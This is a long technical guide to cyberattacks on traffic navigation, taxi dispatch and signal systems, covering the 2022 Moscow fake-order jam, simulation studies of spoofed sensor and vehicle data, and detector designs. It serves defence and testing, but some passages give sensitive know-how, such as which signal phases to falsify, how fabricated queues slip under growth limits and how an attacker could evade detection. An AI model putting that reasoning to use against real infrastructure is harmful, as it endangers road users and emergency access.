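Drivers' compliance can also change while an attack continues. In newer work that also trains a detector for false traffic data, Eghtesad and colleagues let some simulated drivers choose a route other than the one that looks quickest. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) lets drivers' trust change from one day to the next. A driver whom the app sends into a jam on Monday may ignore it on Tuesday. This would weaken a repeated attack, but it would also make accurate warnings less useful.

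### The Yandex Taxi attack

Waniek and colleagues also simulated false advertisements that drew drivers towards one shop. These disrupted traffic near the shop but hardly affected trips that stayed more than a kilometre away. Attackers caused a real jam of this kind in Moscow on 1 September 2022, using false taxi orders instead of advertisements. The orders sent drivers for Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, to one address in the western district of Fili, near the main road Kutuzovsky Prospekt.

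Yandex said that "several dozen drivers received bulk orders", according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*. Holroyd puts the number of drivers in the hundreds in the Euronews report *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow*. Yandex had a reason to make the attack sound small. But Holroyd also describes videos that show dozens of taxis, which fits Yandex's figure better, although a video of one street could miss taxis elsewhere.

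Several dozen taxis would have been enough to cause a serious local jam. At 7 metres each, 50 taxis fill 350 metres of a lane, and 300 would fill more than two kilometres. A waiting taxi also disrupts traffic more than a diverted car, which keeps moving towards its destination. The taxi driver stops to look for the passenger, and if the taxi is in a traffic lane, the road loses capacity just as more taxis arrive.

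Reports of the duration also differ. Yandex said the attack lasted less than an hour, according to DIGIT, and Engadget reports a standstill of about 40 minutes. Holderith (2022), in *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address*, gives a range from 40 minutes to two hours, while Holroyd cites Forbes for a jam of more than two hours. These figures could all be roughly right if the company timed the false orders and reporters timed the traffic, since a queue on a busy road can take much longer to clear than to form.

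Yandex said it had improved its algorithm for detecting and preventing such attacks, and promised to settle compensation for drivers who had been stuck for at least 40 minutes. Newsweek instead describes the fix as repairing a technical vulnerability that had let the hackers break in. Carscoops repeats a report that they had bypassed the company's security mechanisms. It remains unclear whether the attackers misused ordinary customer accounts or got deeper into the system. A limit on orders per account would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

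The hacker group Anonymous claimed responsibility on social media, which is poor evidence of who did it. The jam itself is much better established, because the company confirmed the attack and several people filmed the taxis.

So few vehicles were enough partly because their drivers complied. A driver may ignore a false traffic warning and take a familiar road, but a taxi driver has good reason to follow a false order because it looks like paid work. A driverless taxi would have no driver to become suspicious on arriving in a street full of other empty taxis. Holderith compares the Moscow jam with one earlier that year in San Francisco, where faulty software rather than an attacker left several driverless Cruise taxis stuck at a junction.

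### Tests for navigation and dispatch

A navigation company should run its tests in a separate copy of the service, so that false data cannot reach real drivers. The tester can add slow fabricated vehicles to one road while honest vehicles pass at normal speed, then vary the number of each. The tester should test the quietest hours separately, because a single false vehicle had the most influence in Waze when no other users contradicted it. The tester should also record how many drivers receive a new route and how long all trips take, including those on the roads that receive diverted traffic.

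A city usually can't inspect the app, but it can estimate which diversion routes a false jam would overload. In the two-route example, B has room for 375 more vehicles, or about 35 per cent of A's normal traffic. If the city believes one navigation company guides only 20 per cent of A's drivers, a false jam in that company's app probably won't overload B. If the company guides 60 per cent, the city has good reason to ask the company how it checks a sudden drop in speed and how many drivers it will send down the same road at once. The city should repeat the calculation for rush hour, when B's own traffic may already fill the spare capacity.

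For a dispatch system, the tester can replay an ordinary day and add a burst of false orders for one address. One run should place every order from one account, another should spread them over many accounts, and a third should use several addresses on the same street. The main measure is how many vehicles the system sends before it stops, compared with how many the street can hold. A street with 140 metres of waiting space holds about 20 taxis, so a system that sends 50 has failed even if every order came from a different customer.

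The tester should also replay the end of a concert or football match, when hundreds of genuine passengers may order taxis from the same place. Blocking those orders would leave people stranded, so the system needs a way to send taxis in small groups and wait for the first passengers to get in before sending more.

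## Judge whether simulated delay would become gridlock on real roads

Most figures for the harm done by signal attacks come from simulators, and most are averages. In a simulation of Cologne, for example, the average wait rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. An average wait can triple while every queue still clears at the next green, so such an increase does not show gridlock.

The harm can be separated into three levels: added delay, queues that spill back into a neighbouring junction, and network gridlock, which persists even after the attack stops.

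### What a simulator includes and leaves out

SUMO, an open-source simulator that much of this research uses, simulates each vehicle individually. It has rules for following the car ahead, changing lanes and crossing junctions, and it can simulate pedestrians. Simpler models divide the road into short cells and calculate how many vehicles move from one cell to the next. They are fast enough to test thousands of attacks but don't simulate individual drivers.

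SUMO can hide gridlock because it removes vehicles that stay stuck for too long and later puts them back further along their routes, which the developers call teleporting. The default limit is 300 seconds. Erdmann (2018) explains in *Grid Deadlock* that the limit should not be shorter than the longest signal cycle, because drivers can expect to wait that long at a red light. If an attack held one approach on red for more than 300 seconds, SUMO would start removing the queue that the tester wanted to measure.

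SUMO lets users turn teleporting off, but a simulated jam may then result from an error in the model. The documentation of A/B Street, another traffic simulator, lists causes of such jams, including badly drawn junctions, poor signal plans and vehicles that never change route. It also notes that real people edge around partly blocked turns.

A report should therefore state how many vehicles teleported with and without the attack. *Simulation locked*, a 2020 exchange on SUMO's mailing list, recommends using the number and timing of teleports to tell when a jam began. *Teleporting Vehicle*, an exchange from 2021, suggests tolerating teleports in a large simulation if they affect less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, or five vehicles in 5,000, though the person who gave this rule of thumb knew of no study supporting it. If an attack raises the number of teleports from two to 200, the measured delay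 is too low, and the increase is evidence of blocked roads.

Simulated drivers may also follow the rules more closely than real ones. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* takes its traffic volumes from road sensors in Kuwait but assumes that nobody runs a red light or stops beyond the line. A long queue can turn into gridlock when drivers enter a junction they cannot leave. But real drivers also turn round or find another street, and police can hold traffic back. These omissions distort the result in opposite directions, so scaling a simulated figure up or down would not correct it.

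Simulations usually leave out operators too. Vanderbilt University (2014) describes a demonstration scenario in which a hacker stops traffic by falsifying data for the lights on freeway ramps. The control-centre manager checks the cameras and finds where the false data enters, and controllers run the lights by hand until traffic recovers. The scenario was staged, so it does not show how quickly a real control centre would notice.

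Equipment can also behave differently on real roads. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulation of a road network and ran them in an altered version that stood in for the real road, testing 33 kinds of mismatch across ten networks. Performance fell with mismatches in sensors, signals, traffic or goals, and it fell most when signal changes took effect late. The losses tended to be largest on congested networks, where an attack would also matter most.

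If a simulated junction runs more smoothly than the real one, the percentage increase in delay under attack looks larger because normal delay is so low. But spillback may look less likely than it is, because the real junction has less spare green time. The size of the error on any particular street is unknown, since Al Rafi and colleagues' "real" road was also a simulation and had no pedestrians.

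### A checklist for reading an experiment

1. Is the attack realizable? If the experiment hides real vehicles or sets the lights directly, the attacker needs control of a detector or the signal equipment.

2. Is the comparison fair? The same controller without the attack shows how much harm the attack did. A well-tuned version of the city's existing system shows whether the controller is still worth having.

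3. Did the researchers use several random seeds and levels of demand? In *OracleTSC* (2026), the same controller was run with three seeds and no attack, and the longest average travel time was 74 per cent above the shortest. The paper calls this a narrow band, but many reported attacks have smaller effects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites research on game-playing programs in which comparing averages from five runs made pure noise look like an improvement about half the time. It helps to run each seed twice, once with the attack and once without. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) pairs runs in this way to compare controllers. At least one level of demand should bring the junction close to capacity.

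4. Does the experiment cover more than one junction? *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 164 junctions from Salt Lake City and gave common layouts more weight. Separate junctions show how much the result depends on layout, but only connected ones can show congestion spreading.

5. Does it report delay on each approach as well as the average?

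6. Can the queues spill back? The simulated roads need their real lengths, and the model has to include the junctions behind them. If the model ends halfway along the road, excess vehicles wait outside it and block nobody.

7. How long would an ambulance take? The tester can send one across the area at regular intervals, with its usual signal priority. A green light would not help it if the cars ahead had nowhere to go.

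8. How long does traffic take to recover? The simulation has to continue after the attack stops. If the queues shrink, the harm was temporary congestion, however long they were. If they remain stuck after demand falls, the tester should look for a loop of blocked roads.

### How false counts spread congestion in Ann Arbor

University of Michigan researchers (2018) searched for the false counts that would cause the most delay under actuated and adaptive control. They wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

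maximise D(A), subject to |S| ≤ B and |n′ − n| ≤ ε

D(A) is the total delay that attack A causes. S is the set of places where the attacker falsifies the count, and B is the largest number of places the attacker can reach. At each place, n is the true number of vehicles, n′ is the false number, and ε is the largest change the attacker will risk. The false number must also stay between zero and the number of vehicles the road can hold.

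The traffic model divided roads into 30-metre cells, each with room for four vehicles. Every two seconds, vehicles moved forward if the next cell had room and the signal allowed it. Those that could not move added to the total delay.

The researchers began with an invented junction under actuated control and tried all 80 combinations of raising or lowering the vehicle counts at the stop lines. The worst combination raised total delay to about six times normal. The mildest cut delay by 5 per cent, because hiding vehicles in two quiet left-turn lanes ended their green lights early and left more time for the busier roads. The researchers had already tuned the controller, but its simple rule was still not optimal.

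The worst of 30 attacks on an adaptive controller raised delay by only 34 per cent, to about 7 per cent above the actuated controller's delay with accurate data. The adaptive controller planned far enough ahead to serve every vehicle in view, much like the longer I-SIG plans that resisted a false report when every vehicle was connected. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacks on the two controllers changed counts on different stretches of road.

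The researchers then modelled six neighbouring junctions with actuated control on a real road in Ann Arbor, using an hour of filmed afternoon traffic. The attacker could falsify counts for up to four of the 20 signal phases. The researchers simulated an hour of each of the 87,440 possible attacks and found that the delay depended heavily on which junctions and phases the attacker chose. An owner can find the critical places with far fewer runs. Finding the most harmful single phase, then adding the next worst one at a time, took 148 runs and came close to the maximum delay.

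The most harmful attack on a single phase hid main-road vehicles at one junction. The controller there kept ending the main road's green at its minimum length, and the queue grew until it reached the junction behind. Drivers at that second junction had a green light but no space to move into. Detectors there still registered waiting vehicles, so the second junction's controller kept extending a green that few drivers could use while the cross street waited. The same thing happened at two more junctions, and the main-road queue trapped vehicles turning left out of a busy side road.

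Only the first junction received false data. The other three controllers made the congestion worse while responding to accurate counts, so a city that inspected only the junctions with the longest cross-street queues might examine the wrong equipment.

The simulation is good evidence that a false count can cause spillback across several junctions, but the attacker would need to control a detector to hide the real cars. The simulated drivers could not reroute around the jam, and no operator intervened for an hour. The runs ended before the attack did, so they do not show how long the road would take to recover. The model also covered only a single line of junctions, so queues could not form a loop around a city block.

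### How much control a freeway attack needs

Ramp meters are traffic lights that limit how quickly vehicles join a freeway. In *Creating complex congestion patterns via multi-objective optimal freeway traffic control*, Reilly, Martin and colleagues (2016) tested how precisely someone controlling all the meters could place a jam. They modelled 19.4 miles of freeway in San Diego as 125 sections with nine on-ramps, and calibrated the model with detector data.

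The target was a jam about ten miles long that lasted 20 minutes. The program had to increase traffic density inside the target and reduce it elsewhere. When the researchers gave more weight to the first aim, the jam became denser but spread beyond the target. The program filled the middle of the target by triggering a bottleneck earlier than it would otherwise have formed, so the result relied on a weakness the freeway already had.

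Reilly and colleagues found that controlling more ramps allowed a more precise pattern, but they did not find a minimum number of ramps above which an attack succeeds. The nine real on-ramps were too few for the finer patterns, so the researchers invented a 60-mile freeway with a ramp every 3.75 miles and a 90-mile freeway with 33 on-ramps.

The comparison run kept every ramp meter green, so it does not show how much worse the attack was than normal metering. The freeway model may also understate the jam. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports that the flow out of a congested merge can drop by 10 per cent, but the model's formula leaves this out. The model represents one line of road, so it can show a long jam but not network gridlock.

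### How many disabled vehicles would cut up a city?

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, studied an attack that leaves the signals alone and stops many connected vehicles at once. Two stopped vehicles in neighbouring lanes block a two-lane road if they are less than 14 metres apart along its length, because no car can steer between them. For a road of length L with m disabled vehicles in each lane, the chance of a complete block is:

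P = 1 − (1 − q)^(m²), where q = (14/L)(2 − 14/L)

On a one-kilometre road, a pair of disabled vehicles, one in each lane, has a 2.8 per cent chance of blocking the road. Six disabled vehicles in each lane make 36 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is 1 − 0.972^36, or about 64 per cent. Vivek and colleagues round this to 60 per cent. On a 100-metre road with the same density of disabled vehicles, the formula gives about 10 per cent.

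The researchers used the general version of this formula to block streets at random on a map of Manhattan. At about 13 disabled vehicles per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate parts of similar size. That density is about 10 per cent of the vehicles the streets can hold, or 30 per cent of those present in moderate traffic. Below about ten disabled vehicles per kilometre, people could still reach nearly every hospital and fire station from anywhere on the map, but access fell sharply once the network broke up.

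The threshold assumes that vehicles stop at random positions and stay there. An attacker who could choose the positions might need fewer vehicles. If drivers pushed or steered some of the stopped vehicles aside, the attacker would need more. The calculation also leaves out blockages inside junctions, though the researchers estimate that these would affect only about one junction in the city.

More seriously, the formula treats every single-lane street as blocked whenever the density of disabled vehicles is above zero. At one disabled vehicle per kilometre of lane, a 100-metre street would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The model therefore overstates the network's fragility, especially at low densities.

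Smaller attacks can still do serious damage. In one random example, 2,500 disabled vehicles spread across Manhattan blocked more than 70 per cent of the roads in one neighbourhood. In separate SUMO runs on a similar street grid, attacks below the threshold slowed traffic, and those close to it brought traffic to a stop. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected vehicles among separate communication networks. If each of 20 networks served 5 per cent of the vehicles, hacking one network would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting the city.

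### Testing how vehicles react to false messages

In most signal experiments, false reports change the lights, but the simulated vehicles do not process those reports. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test framework that adds this step. It passes messages through a simulated radio network to driving applications, which can change a vehicle's speed. SUMO then moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's next message reports its new movement. The effects of one false message therefore shape later messages in a closed loop.

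In one sequence, a stationary attacker claimed to be accelerating. The vehicle behind believed the message, began to move, and truthfully reported its movement. A third vehicle acted on that report and also moved off. Editing recorded messages after a simulation would miss this effect, because the third vehicle was responding to a true message.

The framework contains 76 kinds of attack in nine groups. Gaber and colleagues simulated each group separately, all nine together, and one case without an attack. Each run had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 could react to messages. The most harmful group, false speeds and movements, raised collisions from 66 to 105. Four groups had fewer collisions than the run without an attack, which may be chance because all cases shared one set of random seeds.

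The 66 collisions without any attack are also a reason for caution about the model. The researchers turned off SUMO's safe-speed check while a vehicle was obeying an application, and they ran the tests without message security. They measured collisions and near misses rather than delay, so the results don't show whether gridlock would occur. But the framework records every vehicle's movements, so a later study could use it to measure queues.

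### Which level of harm have experiments demonstrated?

| Experiment | Harm demonstrated | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned signal in Cologne | Added delay | Many accepted false vehicles on one approach |
| I-SIG with partial adoption | Added delay, with turning traffic blocking other lanes on the same approach | One vehicle that sends false reports, and knowledge of the system |
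| False travel times in the Sioux Falls network | Added delay across a network | The power to alter travel times on any road |
| Ann Arbor corridor | Spillback through three more junctions | Control of a detector |
| Reilly and colleagues | A freeway jam about ten miles long | Control of every ramp meter |
| Vivek and colleagues | A street network broken into separate parts | The power to stop thousands of vehicles at once |

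None of these experiments shows false data sent to traffic signals causing network gridlock. The Ann Arbor result makes such gridlock plausible, because the same spillback on a grid of short blocks could create a closed loop of blocked roads. To demonstrate this, researchers would need to simulate such a grid at realistic rush-hour demand, with teleporting turned off and drivers able to change route. They would have to identify the loop and show that it remained after the false data stopped and did not form in runs with the same random seeds and no attack.

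## Detect false data before the controller acts on it

Before the controller uses a vehicle report, roadside equipment can check who signed it, whether its claim is physically possible, whether data from an independent sensor match it, and whether it fits with earlier reports. The first two checks need little enough computation to run on every report. Comparing a report with sensor data or earlier reports takes more equipment or more time, but catches false data that the first two checks miss.

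### Authenticate the sender

Each registered vehicle unit signs its reports with a secret key, and a certificate from an issuing authority lets the roadside equipment verify the signature. The roadside equipment can then reject reports from unregistered equipment and detect any change made in transit. A signed timestamp also lets it reject a genuine report that someone recorded and resent later.

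Authentication cannot detect false data signed with a valid credential. An owner can tamper with the unit in their own car, or a thief can take one from someone else's, and the unit will then sign false positions. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, assumes this kind of attacker, who can send false data under their own identity but cannot use another vehicle's.

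Strict authentication still makes some attacks harder. If each vehicle can have only one valid certificate at a time, the 40 fabricated vehicles in the larger Cologne attack would require 40 registered units. This limit would not stop the I-SIG attack, which needed only one vehicle, or false queues reported through cooperative perception. The authority can cancel the certificate of a unit that sends false data, but only after another check has detected the false data.

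### Test whether the report is physically possible

Suppose vehicles can enter a lane no faster than one every two seconds. At most five can arrive in 10 seconds, so a report that the queue grew by 20 vehicles in that time must be wrong, and the controller can reject it without knowing who falsified the data.

The growth limit slows a false queue but doesn't prevent one. If 600 real vehicles arrive an hour, they account for about 1.7 of the five vehicles the limit allows every 10 seconds. Fabricated vehicles can fill the other 3.3, so a false queue of 20 takes a minute to build instead of appearing at once. The limit exposes only false data that exceed it, so the controller still needs a second sensor.

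A queue that does not shrink during green as fast as vehicles can leave may be fabricated. A lane that discharges one vehicle every two seconds should clear 20 vehicles in about 40 seconds of green. The Cologne attacker kept restoring the fabricated queue during green, which would fail this check. But a real queue would also fail it when spillback blocks the exit. A detector at the stop line can distinguish the two cases because a car sits on it only if the queue is real.

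Partial adoption makes these limits harder to set, because I-SIG fills the gaps between reporting vehicles with estimated ones. If a quarter of vehicles send reports, the chance that the next ten arrivals send none is 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent. When a reporting vehicle stops behind those ten, the estimated queue jumps by 11 vehicles even though every report is true. The check should therefore allow for the time since the previous reporting vehicle joined the queue. Eleven vehicles need at least 22 seconds to arrive, so the check should accept the jump after 30 seconds but not after ten.

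A receiver can also check a vehicle's reported position against the radio signal. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) proposes rejecting a report if the claimed position is beyond radio range, or if the claimed distance differs too much from an estimate based on the received signal. That estimate is noisy, so honest reports can fail. Honest vehicles lost trust when each failure also lowered the sender's trust score, so the researchers chose to drop the report without penalising its sender. The test does not work on forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original vehicle.

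### Compare the report with an independent sensor

Chen and colleagues recommended checking I-SIG's vehicle reports against sensors that the road authority controls. This is difficult because traffic cameras usually detect vehicles reliably only to about 100 metres, while vehicle radio typically reaches more than 300, and the most harmful false reports gave positions near the limit of radio range.

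Shen and colleagues dealt with this by using vehicles that the camera can see to judge those that it cannot. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It compares each reported position within camera range with what the camera detects.
2. Beyond that range, it estimates where a vehicle should be from the one in front. A following driver normally keeps a gap of vτ + d, where v is speed, τ is reaction time and d is the spacing when stopped. At 15 metres a second, with τ = 1.5 seconds and d = 7 metres, the gap should be about 30 metres. A vehicle with nobody close ahead should be driving at about the speed limit, so one that claims to be crawling along an empty road looks suspicious.
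3. It estimates the positions of vehicles that send no reports by waiting until the camera can see them, then working backwards.
4. It takes the five most suspicious vehicles and reruns I-SIG's planning without each one. If removing a vehicle cuts the planned delay by more than a set percentage, the detector flags it.

The researchers tested the detector in simulation against the two original I-SIG attacks. The table shows the share of attacked signal plans it caught at different false-alarm rates (the share of attack-free plans it wrongly flagged).

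| False-alarm rate | All vehicles send reports | 75% do | 50% do | 25% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| 5% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 85.6% |
| 3% | 100% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 82.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 69.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 61.6% | 0.5% | 0% |

The paper's main result is at least 95 per cent detection with 7 per cent false alarms. A simulated run of 4,000 seconds contained roughly 70 to 140 plans, so that rate would still produce about five to ten false alarms in little more than an hour at one junction. The perfect results require every vehicle to send reports, which most cities will not see for decades.

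Many of the detector's errors involved an honest driver who had stopped in an otherwise empty lane while waiting to merge into the queue beside it. I-SIG then added nonexistent vehicles to its estimate for that lane. The detector wrongly flagged the driver, but ignoring the report would still have improved the signal plan. This is another reason to separate the decision to ignore a report from the decision to punish its sender.

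Camera errors had little effect on detection. Even at three times their normal size, the typical position error was about five metres, whereas a harmful false report was usually more than 18 metres from the estimated position. Running the detector live reduced its accuracy more, because the calculation took up to about 15 seconds on a small computer. That left about six seconds to wait for other vehicles to come into view before I-SIG made its next plan. With half of vehicles reporting, the false-alarm rate had to rise by five percentage points to keep detection at 98.1 per cent.

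The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could claim a position closer to the expected one, which would probably reduce the harm but might escape notice. Several fabricated vehicles might also make one another look plausible, because the detector uses each vehicle outside camera range to judge the next.

A junction without such a detector can still compare vehicle totals. Mill Cross currently has nothing to check the side-road camera against. A wired loop near the side road's stop line would show how many vehicles leave during each green, and a reported queue of 20 followed by only three departures would be worth investigating. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (Płaczek and Bernas, 2017) notes that roadside sensors cover little of the road and are expensive to install and maintain. Vehicle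 reports are therefore most useful where a city has few sensors, but those places also have the least data to check the reports against.

The second sensor also needs protection, because agreement between two sources is weak evidence that the data is accurate if one person can falsify both. Cerrudo took over a wireless detector. Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework* describes what appears to be the same research, carried out on New York City's detectors with a cheap device.

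### Look for patterns over time

Messages that are believable individually can be implausible as a series. *SECREDAS* (2023), which describes safety and security work on automated vehicles, distinguishes between testing the content of one message and testing successive messages. For example, a vehicle that claims to be 200 metres from the junction and travelling at 15 metres a second cannot honestly claim ten seconds later to be 190 metres away and still travelling at that speed.

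Researchers often test such checks on VeReMi, a public collection of genuine and falsified vehicle messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five kinds of misbehaviour from it: a position that never changes, a true position shifted by a fixed distance, random positions, random speeds, and correct reports sent late. Random positions are easy to recognise because they jump around. A fixed shift is harder to detect because the vehicle's claimed path is smooth and its speed matches its movement, so only an outside sensor or an impossible location can reveal it. None of the five is designed to disrupt a signal plan as much as possible, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a check would catch an attack on I-SIG's late-arrival flaw.

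Other detectors analyze traffic as a whole. In *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System*, Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021) turn snapshots of traffic under I-SIG into images and use them to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, to predict whether a false report at that moment would cause congestion. A second model then checks the traffic flow for congestion. The system declares an attack if congestion was predicted and then occurs.

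That combination does not prove the data is false, because a busy evening could produce a vulnerable moment followed by ordinary congestion. The second check also works only after the harm has begun. The abstract claims good accuracy and timeliness but gives no error rates, so a buyer would need the missed-attack and false-alarm rates before comparing this method with the camera-based detector. A follow-up paper, *Predicting Congestion Attack of Variable Spoofing Frequency for Reliable Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), tries to forecast repeated attacks because existing methods react late.

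*An Evidence Theoretic Approach for Traffic Signal Intrusion Detection* (Chowdhury, Karmakar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 2021 method cannot detect someone who changes data inside the signal controller. Its own detector compares traffic flow, vehicle speed and phase length with historical records, so it can detect the effects of an attack whatever route the attacker used. In simulations of central Melbourne, it caught 82 per cent of attacked cases but also raised an alarm in 29 per cent of normal ones. The false-alarm rate was between 22 and 28 per cent with phase length and speed alone, but between 38 and 48 per cent when traffic flow was added.

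The detector also missed attacks that lasted only one or two signal cycles, because they barely changed the traffic. This gap matters less for preventing congestion, which takes many cycles to build, than for stopping a driver who wants a single green light.

### Detection as a game against an attacker who adapts

Attackers can learn to evade a detector trained on past attacks. In their 2026 study of false navigation data, Eghtesad and colleagues therefore train the attacker and the detector against each other. The attacker can add false delay to the displayed travel time on any road. At each step, the detector uses the current and recent displayed times to decide whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm stops all further false data.

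An invented example shows why adaptation matters. Suppose a navigation company can use a strict or a lenient detector, and an attacker can fake a large or a small jam. The table gives the total delay in vehicle-hours, including 20 from false alarms when the detector is strict.

| | Strict detector | Lenient detector |
|---|---|---|
| Large false jam | 30 | 100 |
| Small false jam | 60 | 50 |

If the company always uses the strict detector, the attacker chooses the small jam and the loss is 60. If it always uses the lenient one, the attacker chooses the large jam and the loss is 100. If it chooses at random, with a 5/8 chance of using the strict detector, the average loss is 56.25 for either attack, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The attacker also has a best mix of the two attacks, and the two sides' mixes together form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by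 changing only its own strategy.

A real network has too many possible strategies to list in a table. The researchers began with an attacker who did nothing and a detector that never raised an alarm. In each round, they used reinforcement learning to train an attack against the current detector, then a detector against the current attacks, and calculated the best mixture of everything trained so far. They allowed ten rounds.

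#### What a false alarm costs in the game

The defender tries to minimise

total travel time + C × number of false alarms

where C is the cost of one false alarm. A high C makes the detector wait for stronger evidence, while a low C makes it react sooner. The experiments set C at 1.0. As the formula is written, one false alarm costs the same as one vehicle spending one extra time step on the road, which is very cheap in a network with thousands of vehicles. A company whose staff have to investigate each alarm should choose a higher cost and retrain the detector.

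The paper reports no false-alarm rate, so its results show how well the detector protects travel time but not how often it would interrupt normal service.

#### Results on three networks

The researchers tested their detector on two artificial road networks and the Sioux Falls test network. They mainly compared it with a simpler detector that learns the usual travel times, and how these vary together, from attack-free traffic. The simpler detector raises an alarm when recent travel times become too unlikely.

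| Network | Junctions | One-way links | Total travel time above normal, with the game-trained detector | Improvement over the best alternative defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial | 6 | 16 | 35% | 4% |
| Larger artificial | 20 | 55 | 24% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 38% | 14% |

The travel times in the table are for the strongest attack the researchers found. The detector also resisted two simpler attacks it was not trained on, and its improvement over other defences was too consistent across 64 runs to be chance. On the smallest network, though, the improvement was 4 per cent, which might not justify the extra complexity.

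The paper's conclusion puts the overall remaining delay at 34 per cent and the overall improvement at 22 per cent. But the results for the three networks average about 32 and 17 per cent, so the separate results are safer to quote.

Even with the best detector, total travel time in Sioux Falls was 38 per cent higher, partly because the attacker had the same unrealistic knowledge and access as in the researchers' 2023 study. However, the model also assumes that a correct alarm immediately removes all false data, which makes the harm look smaller. The guarantee against every attacker holds only if training finds the best possible response each time, which reinforcement learning cannot ensure.

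The most important gap is that normal traffic barely varied in the experiments. The researchers changed the number of vehicles on each trip by only 0.05 per cent, or half a vehicle in 1,000. They argue that penalising false alarms can teach a detector not to flag real congestion after a crash or a large event, but the experiments included neither.

### Why a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high

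A city that checks 100 junctions every five minutes makes 100 × 12 × 24 = 28,800 checks a day. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it gets 288 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the city needs 48 hours of staff time every day to investigate them all.

Suppose someone attacks one junction for an hour, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the affected checks. About 11 of roughly 299 alarms would then be true, which is less than 4 per cent. After a few weeks without any attack, staff will probably stop checking the alarms.

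A detector can have high accuracy, the share of all checks it gets right, and still have this problem, because attacks are rare. *Incident Detection on Junctions Using Image Processing* (2021) tested a related task, finding abnormal vehicle movements with a camera. On real camera data, one version was 97.3 per cent accurate but found only 39 per cent of the abnormal movements. Another found all of them, but two thirds of its alarms were false. On synthetic data, every alarm had been correct. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per junction per day, measured on local traffic.

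Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If errors were independent, three in a row would happen by chance in one check out of a million, and the city would get about one false alarm a month. But with checks five minutes apart, the third alarm comes ten minutes after the first, and in the earlier capacity example, a queue could reach the junction behind in about 11 minutes. Checking every 90-second cycle would bring the third alarm three minutes after the first, but would increase false alarms to about one every ten days.

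Real errors are correlated. A dirty camera lens or a week of roadworks can set off the same alarm all day, so the system should group repeated alarms from one junction into a single case.

### Tell an attack from a crash or a concert

Unusual traffic is a poor sign of an attack because it also has normal causes. Chowdhury and colleagues list weather, roadworks, sports events and school hours among them. Disagreement between independent data sources is better evidence of an attack.

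| Evidence | Crash | Concert | False vehicle reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reports and road sensors agree? | Usually | Usually | No, if the sensors cover the same road |
| What happens just past the queue? | Flow drops | Flow stays high until roads fill | Fewer vehicles pass than the reported queue should release |
| When does it start? | Suddenly | Around the start or end of the event | At any time, perhaps at several junctions at once |
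| What else supports it? | Emergency calls, camera pictures | The event calendar, ticket sales | Nothing outside the suspect data |

A broken sensor can look exactly like an attack in this table. The operator doesn't need to know whether the fault was deliberate before ignoring the faulty data, but should keep the original records for later investigation.

Once false data has caused real congestion, the sources agree about it, as they would have at three of the four affected junctions in Ann Arbor. An investigator should therefore look for where and when the sources first disagreed.

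An attacker could choose the night of a concert, when unusual traffic would help hide false data, and raising every alarm threshold that evening would make the attack even harder to detect. The city can instead expect more vehicles near the venue while still requiring reports and sensors to agree. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) cites research that combines physical sensors with information from drivers and passengers. Their messages might explain a sudden queue, but they can also be false, so they shouldn't overrule a working detector.

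### The privacy cost of stronger identity checks

A permanent certificate would make it easy to link all of a vehicle's reports. It would also let anyone with enough receivers follow that vehicle from home to work, to a clinic or to a political meeting. Connected-vehicle systems therefore usually give each vehicle several short-lived certificates to switch between.

Those certificates can weaken the defence against fabricated vehicles. A dishonest owner with 20 valid at the same time might use them to pass as 20 vehicles, as Qu and colleagues assumed for Monaco. Allowing only one valid certificate in each short period would prevent this, but would make the vehicle easier to follow during that period. The issuing authority also needs a way to link a dishonest unit's certificates when it cancels the unit. Splitting the linking information between two organisations, so that neither can identify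 a driver alone, reduces the risk of routine tracking.

Other identity checks collect different personal data. Reading number plates can confirm that a reported car exists, but it also records drivers who never agreed to send reports. The proposed Waze defence, in which nearby phones confirm each other's presence, creates a record of who was near whom.

Many traffic checks do not need to identify anyone. A loop's car count can show that a reported queue is false, and the detector in the 2026 game uses travel times for whole roads. A city can run these checks on all traffic, check identities only for reports that fail them, and delete the other reports after a short period. Deleting them will make it harder to trace an attack that nobody notices until months later.

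## Limit what the controller can do and plan the fallback

Some false data will get past every check, so a city also needs to limit how badly the controller can respond. The most dependable limits apply to the lights themselves, such as a maximum time that a road can go without a green. Roadside equipment can time each green with its own clock, so it can enforce this limit even when vehicle reports are false.

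### Limits on green time

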